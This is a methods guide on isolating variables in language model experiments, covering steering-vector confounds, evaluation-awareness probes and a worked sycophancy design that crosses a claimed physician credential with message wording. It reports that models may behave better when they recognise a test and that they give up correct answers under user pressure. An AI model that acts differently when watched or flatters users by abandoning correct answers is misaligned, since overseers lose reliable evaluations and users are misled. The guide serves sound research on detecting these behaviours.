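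Pairing doesn't change the formula if the two sides have equal numbers of texts, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the means. Pairing guarantees that whatever the texts in a pair share is equally common on both sides. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) uses both paired and unpaired sets. For truthfulness, it contrasts correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. For sentiment, it subtracts the average over negative sentences from the average over positive ones, so if the positive sentences also tend to be longer, the sentiment vector will include length.

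A less obvious confound arises when testers subtract a model's average activations on cases it gets wrong from those on cases it gets right. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that if most failures belong to one class, the resulting vector captures the class label. Balancing successes and failures within each class would cancel this effect. Vectors from principal component analysis had the same problem, so changing the averaging method is not enough, and a remedy has to change the examples or remove the label direction.

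### Unreliable vectors

Even with suitable pairs, a steering vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for warning signs of this in CAA vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

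These signs help predict whether steering will work, but they don't show what the vector represents. In the worked example, when the format always accompanies the trait, every difference is (2, 3) and the agreement is perfect. If each prompt independently has a half chance of getting the format, the differences are (2, 0), (2, 3), (2, −3) and (2, 0) in equal numbers. Their mean is the pure trait, but their average cosine with that mean is only 0.78. The confounded vector also separates the two sides by more, 3.6 instead of 2, so a tester who chose between the sets by agreement or separation would pick the confounded set.

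Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't determine a unique steering vector. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the logits is approximately Jv, where J is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each number in the activity. If some direction n has no effect on any logit, then Jn = 0, and

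J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

Adding any amount of n therefore produces another vector with the same outputs. The tester's measurements can create a similar ambiguity. If a judge rates only politeness, and only the first number in the worked example affects politeness, (2, 0), (2, 1.5) and (2, 3) all get the same rating.

The argument is exact only while the model responds linearly, and it requires directions that don't affect the outputs. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether such directions are common in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits, including formality and truthfulness, they computed a vector from 50 pairs and added random directions at right angles to it. They measured the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The mean was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.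 A larger test with 50 directions per trait gave means of 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment on both models and politeness on Llama, so the equivalence is weaker in those cases.

They also compared the mean difference with the first principal component. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was only 0.19. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because d compares the two steered conditions with each other and would also be small if both vectors barely changed the text. If each vector has a clear effect, part of the second points against the first, and the rest has to offset that part. The experiments support the claim that similar output scores can come from different directions, but they don't show that the direction never matters.

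### Vectors that steer and vectors that generalise

Some differences between vectors appear only when the format changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this on two Llama and two Qwen models, using seven relations between words, such as a word and its opposite. The models had to infer the relation from a few examples, written as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, or multiple-choice questions in English.

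Function vectors and concept vectors are both sums of the outputs of selected attention heads. Function vectors use the heads that most increased the probability of the right answer in activation patching. Concept vectors use the heads whose activity was similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, with no overlap between their top five in any of the four models.

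Opiełka and colleagues found that open-ended and multiple-choice prompts produced function vectors for the same relation that were nearly at right angles. This clearly affected steering. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B read examples of opposites, then translations into French, and had to respond to "salty". Without steering, it favoured the French translation and gave the English opposite, "sweet", a probability of 2%.

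| Source of the vector | Main effect of the function vector | Main effect of the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" rises by 56 points | "sweet" rises by 49 points |
| Open-ended French | The start of a French opposite rises by 31 points | "sweet" rises by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket rises by 53 points | "sweet" rises by 35 points |

The multiple-choice function vector steered the model towards starting a multiple-choice answer. Concept vectors carried over between formats more consistently than function vectors did. However, their gains were usually smaller when the source and the test had the same format, and they had little effect without examples in the prompt. Choosing the vector with the largest effect in the original format would therefore tend to select one that mixes the relation with the format.

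### Tests and real use

The same mixture is especially hard to avoid in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Safety tests are misleading if a model behaves better under test than in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often mentioned being tested. Researchers look for a direction that separates tests from real use. But many tests are multiple-choice questions in neutral language, while real requests tend to be conversational, so a prompt's format usually changes with its label.

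*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) studied six models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Llama-3 families, the smallest with 1 billion parameters. Each model classified prompts as tests or real use and explained its reasoning. Half the material came from a dataset on whether a model is under oversight, and the other half contrasted school mathematics problems with real user chats. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, sorted the explanations by the cue they mentioned.

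Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons in the models below 5 billion parameters and about 60% in those near 12 billion. In the larger models, the share of reasons that involved recognising a known benchmark or inferring the prompt's purpose rose to about 35%. The judge agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, but Singh and Chaudhary caution that a model's explanation may not match its internal computation. A larger model might use the same cues as a smaller one and describe them differently.

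They also computed a mean-difference vector from a 204-prompt contrastive dataset and subtracted it at strength 0.6 in four layers. On 200 prompts that the models had confidently classified as tests, they measured how often the classification changed to real use. They compared steering, having another model rewrite the prompt, and doing both.

| Model | Both | Rewriting alone | Steering alone |
|---|---|---|---|
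| Gemma 3 1B | 66.5% | 46.5% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.0% | 56.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 70.5% | 40.5% | 39.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 69.5% | 59.5% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 78.0% | 48.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 63.0% | 39.0% | 25.5% |
| Average | 70.6% | 48.2% | 27.0% |

The combination worked best on every model, but the label flips don't show what the vector represents. Subtracting a direction for "looks like an exam" could flip the label as easily as subtracting one for "someone is testing me". The rewriting also changed more than the format, because the editor inserted phrases associated with real use. The flip rate measures only how the model labels the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model behaves differently afterwards.

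Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied format and purpose independently. The standard contrast was between benchmark questions and casual user requests of matched length. Devbunova then had a model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue dataset as tests in a casual format. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test.

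| Prompts used to train the probe | Benchmark test | Casual test | Casual request | Request in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe makes the same two errors as the vector (2, 3) in the worked example. It classifies almost every request in benchmark format as a test and misses every casual test. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, has almost no effect, so the probe responds to structure more than to style.

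The second probe corrects nearly all of these errors, but it may not be detecting the model's concept of being tested. Its training data included examples from all four sources, and the first line of a dialogue need not suggest a test, so the probe could have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset. Trying it on casual tests from a new source would help show which it learned. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the datasets are only stand-ins and doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

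*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reused these prompts to test the models' own classifications. It measured them with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen request. Guessing gives 0.5. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491. Both recognised tests in benchmark format but also classified nearly all requests in that format as tests. The best model still reached 0.622, so format doesn't explain every correct classification.

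### The wording of the contrast

Even when the prompts' formats match, the tester must still choose how the prompts announce a test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as real use. Pairing each test wording with each real-use wording gave 36 contrasts around identical task text. Two directions from the same wording, computed on different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged only 0.37.

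The directions were therefore stable but specific to their wording. Drawing new examples without changing the wording would not reveal this, so the stability of CircuitSteer's vectors under redrawn examples cannot rule out the same dependence. In Noël's design, one task was enough to recover a wording's direction almost exactly, so adding tasks could hardly change it.

The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of tests. Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models by how well each direction separated tests from real requests in an existing dataset. When the description of a test stayed the same and only the description of real use changed, the correlation between score and model size went from +0.94 to −0.82. Across all 36 contrasts, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but the trends mostly reappeared on separate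 halves of the scoring data, and two other model families also had positive correlations for some contrasts and negative ones for others.

Consistent differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Noël estimated the reliability of the scores for ranking the models as 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, with one wording and one sample of tasks. Reliability would rise to 0.021 with unlimited tasks and to 0.541 with unlimited wordings.

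The scoring dataset is also confounded, because its tests are artificial multiple-choice questions and its real-use prompts come from users, so surface form alone largely separates the two. Noël found that directions with no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Singh and Chaudhary validated their vectors on the same dataset, so good separation there is weak evidence that the vectors represent being tested.

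### What successful steering leaves open

If a tester adds (2, 3) to the activity in the worked example, the model becomes more polite and also uses more bulleted lists. A judge who rates only politeness will report success. Steering shows that something in the vector affects the measured behaviour, but it could be the trait, a confound that produces similar outputs, or both.

A common control adds a random vector of the same length. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a random direction changed the judged score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. Nayan and colleagues also found that their evaluation vectors changed performance on three tasks while random ones didn't. These controls show that not just any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but they don't rule out a confound such as the prompts' format, because a random vector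 is unlikely to contain much of the format either.

Tests give stronger evidence when the trait and the confound would produce different results. A vector for a meaning should keep favouring that meaning after the tester reassigns the answer letters, and a vector from multiple-choice prompts should affect free text without making the model write option brackets. A vector should also not affect cases where the trait doesn't apply. When Riedler and colleagues combined steering with a prompt, the models asked for clarification or listed several answers on 86.4% of ambiguous questions, but they also did so on 66.3% of clear ones, so the intervention promoted these responses without teaching the models when to use them.

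The control can also be a vector for a rival trait. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) builds vectors for two competing ethical frameworks with the same method and data, so that only the framework named in the instruction differs. If both vectors raise the first framework's score by 0.4, the first vector has no effect specific to its framework, even if a random vector leaves the score unchanged. Both vectors may just make the model reason more about ethics. According to the paper's title, the vectors were interchangeable. The method also requires a check that prompting the model with a framework raises that framework's score and lowers its rival's, since otherwise the scores might not distinguish the two frameworks.

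## How to design a test that isolates the variable

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model withdraws a correct answer more often when the user claims to be a physician. This invented example can illustrate every step of the method, from wording the messages to searching for components. Its figures are also invented.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) concludes that a user's opinion sways models regardless of the expertise the user claims. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) disputes a finding of this kind because the prompts behind it described a level of skill, such as being "able to work independently on common tasks", rather than a recognised role. It adds that models may discount credentials that users claim for themselves.

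That second objection can't be the whole explanation. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) had users introduce themselves with phrases such as "As a board-certified physician". When a self-described physician disputed a correct medical answer, the model's odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high as when a layperson did. The odds ratio was 2.19 for medical students but only 1.23 for nurses, so the effect doesn't simply follow clinical experience.

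Wording, rather than the variable being tested, could plausibly explain a difference in results. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, 2026) separated stated credentials from style and found that a sophisticated tone made some models defer more than an explicit claim of expertise did.

### Crossing the credential with the wording

In the example, the model answers a medical question correctly. The user then disputes the answer and proposes a wrong one, X. The withdrawal rate is the share of final replies that no longer give the correct answer.

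A tester who imagines how each person would write might compare these messages:

- "That doesn't look right. I think it's [X]."
- "I am a physician. That does not appear to be correct. I think the answer is [X]."

The second message adds a credential, but it is also more formal. A crossed design separates the effects of these two features by including every combination, so the tester also writes a formal message without the credential and a plain message with it.

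| Wording | No credential | Claims to be a physician |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 24% |
| Formal | 32% | 40% |

The average effect of each feature is the mean of its effects at the two levels of the other feature:

credential = ½ [(24 − 20) + (40 − 32)] = 6 points

wording = ½ [(32 − 20) + (40 − 24)] = 14 points

Comparing only the original two messages gives a difference of 40 − 20 = 20 points. The credential's average effect is 6 of those points, and the wording's average effect is the other 14. In a two-by-two design, the two average effects always add up to this difference between opposite corners of the table.

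The credential's effect also depends on the wording. It is 4 points in a plain message and 8 in a formal one, and the difference between these effects is the interaction:

interaction = (40 − 32) − (24 − 20) = 4 points

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. The credential multiplies the withdrawal rate by 1.2 in plain messages and by 1.25 in formal ones, so an analysis of ratios would find almost no interaction.

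Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, used the same formulas and found a much larger interaction. Seven models answered multiple-choice questions in six African languages, then received a follow-up message that named a wrong option. The message presented the option either as a candidate or as the correct answer, and either did or didn't ask the model to verify the question independently. Calling the option correct raised the rate at which models chose it by 20.5 percentage points without the request to verify and by 40.2 points with it.

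If a tester had included a request to verify in both arms, the comparison would have been fair, but the measured effect would have been about twice as large as without the request. Holding a feature constant therefore stops it from being a confound, but the result can still depend on it, even if it seems neutral. When a constant feature might matter, the tester can cross it with the variable being tested, although each extra two-level feature doubles the number of arms.

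The credential also has to stay in the same position. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an unchanged claim of authority from the start of the prompt to the end raised deference in all five models, by up to 9.9 points.

All four arms should continue from the same stored first answer. If the user mentioned being a physician in the opening question, the credential could change which questions the model got right, and the arms would cover different questions. One correct answer may also be a lucky guess. When Awuni and colleagues reordered the options and asked again, only 611 of 1,415 cases gave a readable correct answer. In these cases, calling the wrong option correct had an effect of 34.8 points, against 30.4 overall, so guessing doesn't explain the effect.

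### When two features cannot be crossed

Some combinations don't exist. In SycEval, for example, an objection can't come before the model's answer without naming an answer itself.

With three arms, the tester can still divide the naive contrast between wording and the credential, but the split depends on which arm is missing. Suppose the tester can't write a convincing plain message from a physician. The remaining rates are 20%, 32% and 40%, so wording accounts for 12 points and the credential for 8. If the formal message without a credential is missing instead, the rates are 20%, 24% and 40%, so the credential accounts for 4 points and wording for 16. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives the credential's effect in formal messages and the second gives its effect in plain ones. Neither gives the credential's average effect of 6 points or shows the interaction.

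If both middle arms are impossible, the tester may be able to vary the degree of formality. Physicians' messages might range from moderately to very formal, and other people's from casual to moderately formal. The tester can then compare the model's responses to the moderately formal messages from both groups. A regression on the full range would rely on a guess about how formality affects responses outside this overlap.

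If there is no overlap, the tester should make a claim about the combination, such as "formal messages from physicians cause more withdrawals than plain messages from laypeople". That may be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy the model, but it doesn't show whether the formality, the sender's profession, or both caused the difference.

Sometimes the intended variable is a combination of features. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) studies questions that conflict with medical evidence, either by favouring an alternative treatment or by doubting an evidence-based one. It crosses the type of treatment with a positive or negative framing, so the conflicting questions and the other questions both include each treatment type and each framing. Neither feature alone can explain an average difference between the two sets.

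### Positive controls

A positive control is an arm that should produce a known effect. If it doesn't, the test can't be trusted to detect the effect under study.

In the example, the tester could instruct the model to accept every correction from the user, which should raise the withdrawal rate to nearly 100%. If the measured rate is only 50%, the model may be ignoring the instruction, or the scoring program may be missing replies such as "You're right, I apologise" that don't state a new answer.

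A change from 20% to 100% is easy to detect, so this control doesn't show that the test can detect a 6-point change. To check that, the tester can give the instruction on a random 7.5% of prompts. If the model always follows the instruction, the expected rate is 0.075 × 100% + 0.925 × 20% = 26%, and the analysis should find the 6-point increase.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) planned to measure sycophancy with questions that turned out to test only factual recall. Gringras added a proper sycophancy benchmark and kept the old questions as a comparison without safety content. A positive control, such as an arm with strong pressure from the user, is also one way to notice such a problem before the main run.

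A small effect can also be hard to detect when the model rarely shows the behaviour being tested. GPT-OSS-120B, which Ping and colleagues tested, gave in to 0.33% of laypeople's challenges and 0.50% of physicians'. A difference of several percentage points would have been easy to see, but detecting a difference of a tenth of a point would take an enormous number of trials. The tester can use harder questions or stronger objections to make the model give in more often, although the result then applies only to those conditions.

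### Placebo edits

A placebo edit changes the prompt in the same way as the real edit but leaves out the intended variable. "I am a physician" adds a credential, but it also adds a sentence and a personal detail about the user. The tester can add "I'm a gardener" to the plain message to measure how much of the effect any such sentence would produce. If the withdrawal rate in plain messages is 20% with no occupation, 21% for the gardener and 24% for the physician, only 3 points of the physician's 4-point increase are specific to that credential.

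*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) compares "I think the correct answer is" with a version that first adds "I am a Medical Expert". That contrast measures the effect of the whole addition, and a placebo of the same length would show how much of that effect comes from the claim of expertise.

An irrelevant sentence can have a large effect. Gupta and colleagues added a placebo sentence, "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening", to a user's objection. This raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up a correct answer from 59.5% to 70.0% on 38 questions, but barely changed the rate for two Qwen models. With a request for a concise answer in place of the placebo, matched in length to within one token, Llama's rate was 68.2%. Without the placebo for comparison, the request would have appeared to raise the rate by 8.7 points, when it actually gave a rate 1.8 points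 lower than the placebo did, a difference that was not significant.

A different kind of placebo keeps the credential but changes the subject to one on which a physician has no special authority, such as geography. If the credential raises withdrawals as much for questions about capital cities as for questions about drugs, the model is probably not responding to medical expertise in particular.

### Held-out templates

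A tester often revises a template after a small trial run. If each revision makes the credential's effect larger, the final result may come from accidents of wording. The tester should therefore set aside some templates (held-out templates), preferably written by someone else, and run them only when the design is final. Testing new questions in the old template isn't enough, because the template's wording stays the same.

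Awuni and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B chose the wrong option in 70.8% of cases with one message in Twi, but in 4.2% with a paraphrase of that message. A study with a single wording could have reported either figure. Results were more consistent across their three English families of messages, but the effect of calling the wrong option correct still ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points.

Wang also wrote every item in four templates. The interference from a word's familiar meaning was 3.15 when the prompt presented the new meaning as a rule in a game and 1.75 when it used the style of a technical document. It was positive in all four templates, so the results are better evidence that the interference exists than of how large it is.

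Paraphrases need checking too, because a new wording can change the intended variable. Awuni and colleagues had native speakers review 36 templates in two separate reviews, which agreed on whether to accept or revise 29 of them. Some drafts needed changes because they implied the proposed answer was wrong, which would have altered the condition.

### Counting independent prompts

A tester who fills each of 10 templates with 100 different questions gets 1,000 prompts, but they carry less information than 1,000 prompts with separate wordings. If one template happens to make the credential more persuasive, it does so in all 100 of its prompts.

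The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is the share of the total variation that lies between templates, so 0 means that prompts from the same template are no more alike than any others, and 1 means that they all give the same result. The tester should calculate it for the quantity under study, here the credential's effect on each prompt. With m prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent prompts is

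effective number = total prompts / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 prompts are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 1,000 / 20.8, or about 48 independent prompts. Adding more fillings hardly helps, because 10 templates can never be equivalent to more than 10 / 0.2 = 50 independent prompts. If the same 1,000 prompts were divided among 100 templates, they would be equivalent to 1,000 / 2.8, or about 357.

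The effective number of prompts can determine whether the test detects an effect. Suppose the credential's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 50 points. Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, so an average effect of 6 points appears distinguishable from zero. With an effective number of 48, the margin is about 14 points, and the effect could easily be zero. With 100 templates, the margin is about 5 points.

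Repeated replies to the same prompt also form clusters, as do one question's results across several templates. Awuni and colleagues analysed 1,415 cases from only 100 questions, which were translated into six languages and given to seven models. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled whole questions with all their linked cases, which gave an interval of 28.4 to 32.3 points for the effect of calling the wrong option correct. The interval widened to 20.7 to 42.0 points when they also resampled the three families of messages.

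The narrower interval is right for claims about those three families, and the wider one is closer to right for claims about other wordings. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that three families are too few to estimate the uncertainty across wordings well.

### Comparing each question with itself

Models give way far more often on some questions than on others. In the conversations that Ping and colleagues studied, the odds of a model giving way were about 16 times higher on a question one standard deviation above average than on an average question. The odds for a model one standard deviation above average were 5.6 times those for an average model. If the physician arm happened to get more of the questions on which models tend to give way, that could easily produce a false effect.

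A paired analysis avoids this by using every question in every arm and calculating the credential's effect separately for each question. It also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose withdrawal rates have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions in each arm and a correlation of 0.8 between the two arms. With 100 questions in each arm, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points if the arms use different questions and 1.9 if they use the same ones. Without pairing, the tester would need five times as many questions in each arm for the same precision.

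Pairing doesn't remove the clustering by template, so the tester should average the paired effects within each template or use a statistical model that includes both levels. Ping and colleagues used a mixed-effects model that gave each question and each AI model its own overall rate of giving in. But they estimated a single physician effect across all questions and AI models, which can make the uncertainty about that effect look too small.

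Comparisons between models also need a direct test. A credential may have a significant effect on one model and a non-significant effect on another even when the two effects are almost equal. The tester should calculate the difference between the models' effects on each shared question and test that difference, as Gupta and colleagues did for the position of an instruction.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

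If the credential's estimated effect on another model is 1 point and isn't statistically significant, the credential could still have an effect on that model, because a small test could miss even a large effect.

An equivalence test can show that an effect is negligible. Before the run, the tester chooses the smallest effect that would matter, for example 3 points. In the usual version, the test passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the effect lies between −3 and 3. An estimate of 1 with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5 passes, but the same estimate with an interval from −5 to 7 is inconclusive.

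An effect can be statistically significant and still negligible. Gringras tested models inside scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several copies. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both changes were statistically significant but within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An equivalence test on the average of these two changes could have passed even though neither change was small.

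### Fixing the contrast in advance

The four withdrawal rates in the example support several answers to the original question. The credential's effect is 4 points in plain messages, 8 in formal ones and 6 on average, while the naive contrast gives 20. A tester who chooses among these figures after seeing the results will tend to favour the most striking one.

Before the run, the tester should therefore write down the main contrast, templates, questions, scoring rules, reasons for excluding a reply, number of trials and margin for any equivalence test. Exclusions matter because one arm may produce more unreadable replies than another. Awuni and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 997 cases in which every reply was readable, and the main effect rose only from 30.4 to 32.5 points.

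Gringras registered the plan publicly and listed 29 choices that could affect the analysis. The main check varied three of them, which gave 18 versions of the analysis, and a broader exploratory check covered 384. Registration didn't prevent the mistake about the sycophancy questions, but it let readers see the change of plan. Ideas that come up after registration are still worth testing if the report labels them as exploratory.

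### From the behaviour to the components

After measuring the credential's effect, the tester can look for the components that produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow contrasts to explore and a wide set of prompts to confirm.

A narrow contrast changes as little of the prompt as possible, such as replacing "physician" with "gardener", provided that both words have the same number of tokens. This reduces a problem in each direction of patching. When the prompts differ in many ways, restoring one component often has no visible effect because the other differences remain, and corrupting one component often disrupts the behaviour in ways that have little to do with the variable.

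The search can start with the residual stream at each layer and position, then move to individual attention heads and MLP layers, and end with path patching. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another, so it can show whether a head that detects the credential affects the answer directly or through a later head.

The tester repeats the search with several contrasts, each time measuring the logit for X minus the logit for the correct answer. A "yes" means that patching the component changes this difference by more than a threshold set in advance. The naive contrast compares a formal message from a physician with a plain message from a gardener, so it varies both formality and occupation. The results are illustrative.

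| Component | Physician or gardener, plain | Physician or gardener, formal | Formal or plain, both gardeners | Gardener or baker, both plain | Naive contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Head B | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Head C | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Head D | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| MLP layer E | No | No | No | No | No |

Head A is the best candidate for carrying information about the credential, because it responds to "physician" in both wordings and to neither of the other changes. Head B responds to the credential only in formal messages, so it may help produce the interaction. Head C responds to wording, and head D to any change of occupation. The naive contrast finds all four heads but doesn't distinguish them.

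The gardener and baker prompts in this table should give almost the same output, so normalising the effect would mean dividing by nearly zero, and the tester has to use the raw change in the logit difference instead. Formal and plain messages also rarely have matching tokens, so the tester can either patch only the final position or limit the change to single words with equal token counts, such as "wrong" and "incorrect".

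MLP layer E never appears, although the model might need it to process the question. The wide set can reveal this because it changes the medical question, the proposed answer, the occupation and the wording together. The tester replaces all activity outside the proposed circuit with activity from these prompts and checks whether the circuit still gives the same pattern of logit differences across the four arms. If the model needs E, a circuit of only heads A and B would fail. The tester can then add E, or claim only that A and B carry the credential while the rest of the model runs normally.

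The components also need to be tested on prompts that weren't used to choose them. Wang split the items at random 200 times for each model to check whether patching three words together still beat patching the best pair on held-out items. On average it did in all five models, by 0.11 to 0.39 of the gap between the clean and corrupted prompts. All of these items used the game-rule template, so the check covers new words but not new ways of phrasing the prompt. Resampling the prompts would show how stable the selected components are, and a transfer test would show whether they also work in another template.

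### Tight control and realistic prompts

Matching two prompts more closely may make them less like what people write. A physician who disagrees with a medical answer would probably give a reason, mention a patient or use technical terms. Adding only "I am a physician" to a bare objection isolates the credential, but it may sway the model less than a real physician's message would.

Wang acknowledges a similar limit, since short templates are shorter and simpler than the documents in which people redefine words. Multiple-choice questions are another compromise. They are easy to score, but Gringras found that removing the options from otherwise identical questions usually changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. Scores on one of the five benchmarks stayed almost the same. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, which may account for part of the changes.

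Awuni and colleagues ran a natural version of their experiment, with follow-up messages in the same African language as the question, and a controlled version with follow-up messages in English, which made it easier to vary one feature at a time. When the message only suggested the wrong option and asked the model to verify, models chose that option 29.3% of the time in the natural version and 26.8% in the controlled one. When the message called that option correct, the rate was 48.3% in the natural version, compared with 67.0% or 74.7% in the controlled one, depending on whether the message also asked the model to verify. The controlled version separates the causes better, but its effects may be larger than those in ordinary conversation.

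Even a perfectly controlled estimate doesn't directly predict the difference in real use, because the features occur together there. Suppose 80% of physicians' messages are formal, compared with 30% of other people's. The rates in the four arms predict withdrawals for

physicians: 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 24% = 36.8%

others: 0.3 × 32% + 0.7 × 20% = 23.6%

The expected difference is 13.2 points, between the credential's average effect of 6 and the naive figure of 20. The tester needs the crossed design to measure the credential's effect, and data on real messages to estimate how often each combination occurs.

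A sample of real conversations can then test the prediction. If the observed difference is close to 13 points, the controlled result probably carries over. If it is 30, physicians' messages must differ from others in ways the templates left out, such as the reasons they give. The tester can add those features to the next crossed design.

### What a report should disclose

A reader needs enough detail to find a confound that the tester missed. For a test like the one in the example, the report should include:

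1. **The exact text of every arm**, including system prompts, formatting instructions and the position of each sentence, with a note of any differences that remain besides the intended variable.
2. **The claim and the main contrast**, with the date on which the tester fixed them and a label on every later analysis.
3. **The result for each arm**, as well as the differences. Readers can calculate the interaction from four withdrawal rates but not from an average effect of 6 points.
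4. **The numbers of templates, questions, models and repeated replies**, and which of these the confidence interval treats as a sample from a larger population.
5. **The results for each template and each model**, including the held-out templates and any wording that failed.
6. **The filters**, with the number of prompts that each one removed. If the test covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, the report should give the share that qualified.
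7. **The scoring method**, the number of unreadable replies in each arm and any check against human judgement. Gringras found that a keyword-based scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.
8. **The controls**, including positive controls that failed, placebo edits that had an effect and the margin for any claim that an effect is negligible.
9. **The details of any search for components**: the clean and corrupted prompts, the direction of patching, the output measure and rival answer, the threshold, and what replaced the activity outside the circuit.
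10. **The raw replies and the code**, so that others can score them again. Awuni and colleagues prepared an archive that also contains the analysis plans they fixed before each stage, with digital fingerprints that would reveal later changes.
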